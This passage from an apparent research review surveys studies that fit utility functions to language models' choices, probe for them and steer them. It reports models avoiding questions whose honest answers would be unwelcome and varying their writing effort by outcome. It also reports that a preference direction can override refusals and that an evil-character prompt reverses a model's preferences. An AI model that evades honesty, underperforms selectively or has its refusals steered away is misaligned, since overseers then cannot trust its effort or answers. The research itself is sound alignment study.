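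Luo and colleagues combined the two tools in one controller. At each decision, the probe ranked the actions and the learned map supplied an edit favouring the top one. This raised the average shopping reward of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.358 to 0.452 and changed 55.1% of the steered decisions. The other two models gained less, from 0.473 to 0.501 and from 0.417 to 0.458. In the grid, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 30 of 100 test maps, up from 14, and the larger models reached it on six and nine more maps.

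The models' activations clearly contained information that could have improved their choices. But the controller linked that information to the action, so its success doesn't show that the models make this link on their own. The learned edits may also encode information other than value. When a cell becomes blocked, the model's representation of the map changes too, and an edit based on that change might work by making the model represent a wall in the way.

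### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

The probes described so far start from a quantity that researchers selected, such as the chance of success, and don't show whether the model's choices follow it. Researchers can also start from the choices, fit a utility function to them, and then look for that function inside the network. The fit test is then much easier to pass, because the function was made to match the choices. It is still uncertain whether the model uses the function and whether the function predicts anything beyond the choices in the experiment.

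Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. There were 500 outcomes, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers so that the probability of choosing x over y was

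Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. As models grew, the utility of a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from hidden states, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They take this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally. They also warn against confusing a model's own values with the reward model used in its training.

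These numbers do better on the type test than a critic's estimates because they score described outcomes rather than future reward. But they can include forecasts too. In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues described situations that could lead to a good or a bad result with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more its utilities for the starting situations resembled a value function derived from the results. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. A high fitted utility can therefore mean that the model expects a situation to lead to something good.

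In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then fitted penalties for false alarms, missed cases and deferrals. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm and deferral isn't an option, the model should diagnose the disease whenever its probability exceeds 20%. A model that diagnoses it at a reported 10% either treats missed cases as worse than that or believes the disease is more likely than it reported.

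The models were fairly consistent, but all of them had trouble describing the costs that best explained their decisions, which is one reason not to rely on a model's own account of its utility function. They also had trouble adopting other costs on request. The method depends on the probabilities the models report, though Yamin and colleagues found that asking for them in other ways did not significantly change the results.

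A consistent ranking also doesn't guarantee meaningful numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. If a model estimates $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also judge that the person would be indifferent to paying $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers were so inconsistent in this way that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, but even a good ranking of a model's own preferences doesn't provide the exact differences in utility that Jiang's measure of misalignment, for example, requires.

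### A preference direction that changes choices

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model both contains and uses a value estimate. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which task in a pair to complete, fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues did, and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It stayed above 0.8 on topics left out of the probe's training.

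Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe had only learned which topics the model likes. They trained a second probe on the output of a separate network that encodes the meaning of a text, and it predicted the utilities less well. They also told Gemma to play an evil character. The original probe normally scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same subject, but under the evil character it scored them 1.15 points above. The second probe still scored harmful tasks lower, so the meaning of the text alone didn't account for the reversal.

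They then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracting it from those describing the other. The probability of choosing the first task went from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign of the edit. Random edits of the same size had no effect. So a number fitted to the model's choices passes the use test, at least for choices between two tasks in one model. The same method failed on Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe predicted that model's choices even better. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the failure may be due to the direction used for steering.

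Even in Gemma, this direction may not represent the model's utility. Gilg and colleagues found several directions, at right angles to one another, that could predict the preferences, and they claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is unique. The same direction also separated true statements from false ones and could override the model's refusals. It may represent something like "suitable in this context", which would affect choices between tasks without being what the model ultimately aims for.

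The evil character raises another problem for writing down a single U_A. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant, though both characters ran on the same weights. The probe trained on the assistant still partly predicted the evil character's choices (correlation 0.24), and steering with it also influenced them. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the characters share part of the mechanism behind their preferences. If so, the network has a constant way of marking options as good, and the prompt helps determine which options it marks.

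### From choices to effort

People usually work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome had been on offer.

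Texts written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better texts, since those written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with texts written without one.

Zhou and Ackerman report that offering a model its favourite outcome worked no better than offering none. This counts against one possible defence, that a model may want both outcomes enough to do its best for either. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did not ignore it completely. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written without any mention of a sponsor. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been showing a learned reaction to harmful content rather than calculating consequences.

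The fitted utilities therefore pass the fit test in the setting where Zhou and Ackerman measured them but fail the transfer test in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when they answered one-off questionnaire questions than when they played strategic games. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that the length of time models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives it, so outcomes do seem to affect effort in some settings.

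Part of the problem may be that choices between imaginary outcomes have no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with imaginary outcomes. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's Elo rating by 310 points, so a model would choose it over an otherwise equal question only about 14% of the time.

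These choices have consequences, but a utility function may not be the best explanation for them. Wang and colleagues had constructed the models' favourite questions to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything. A model that merely favoured text it was already likely to produce would also choose those questions. The preference might then reflect the model's existing probabilities, as the term β ln π_ref(y) does in the formula for preference training.

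Steering could help decide between these explanations. If Gemma's preference direction represents how much the model wants something, adding it to the activations on the description of the sponsor's outcome should make the essay better, but if it only marks which option to pick, the essay's quality shouldn't change.
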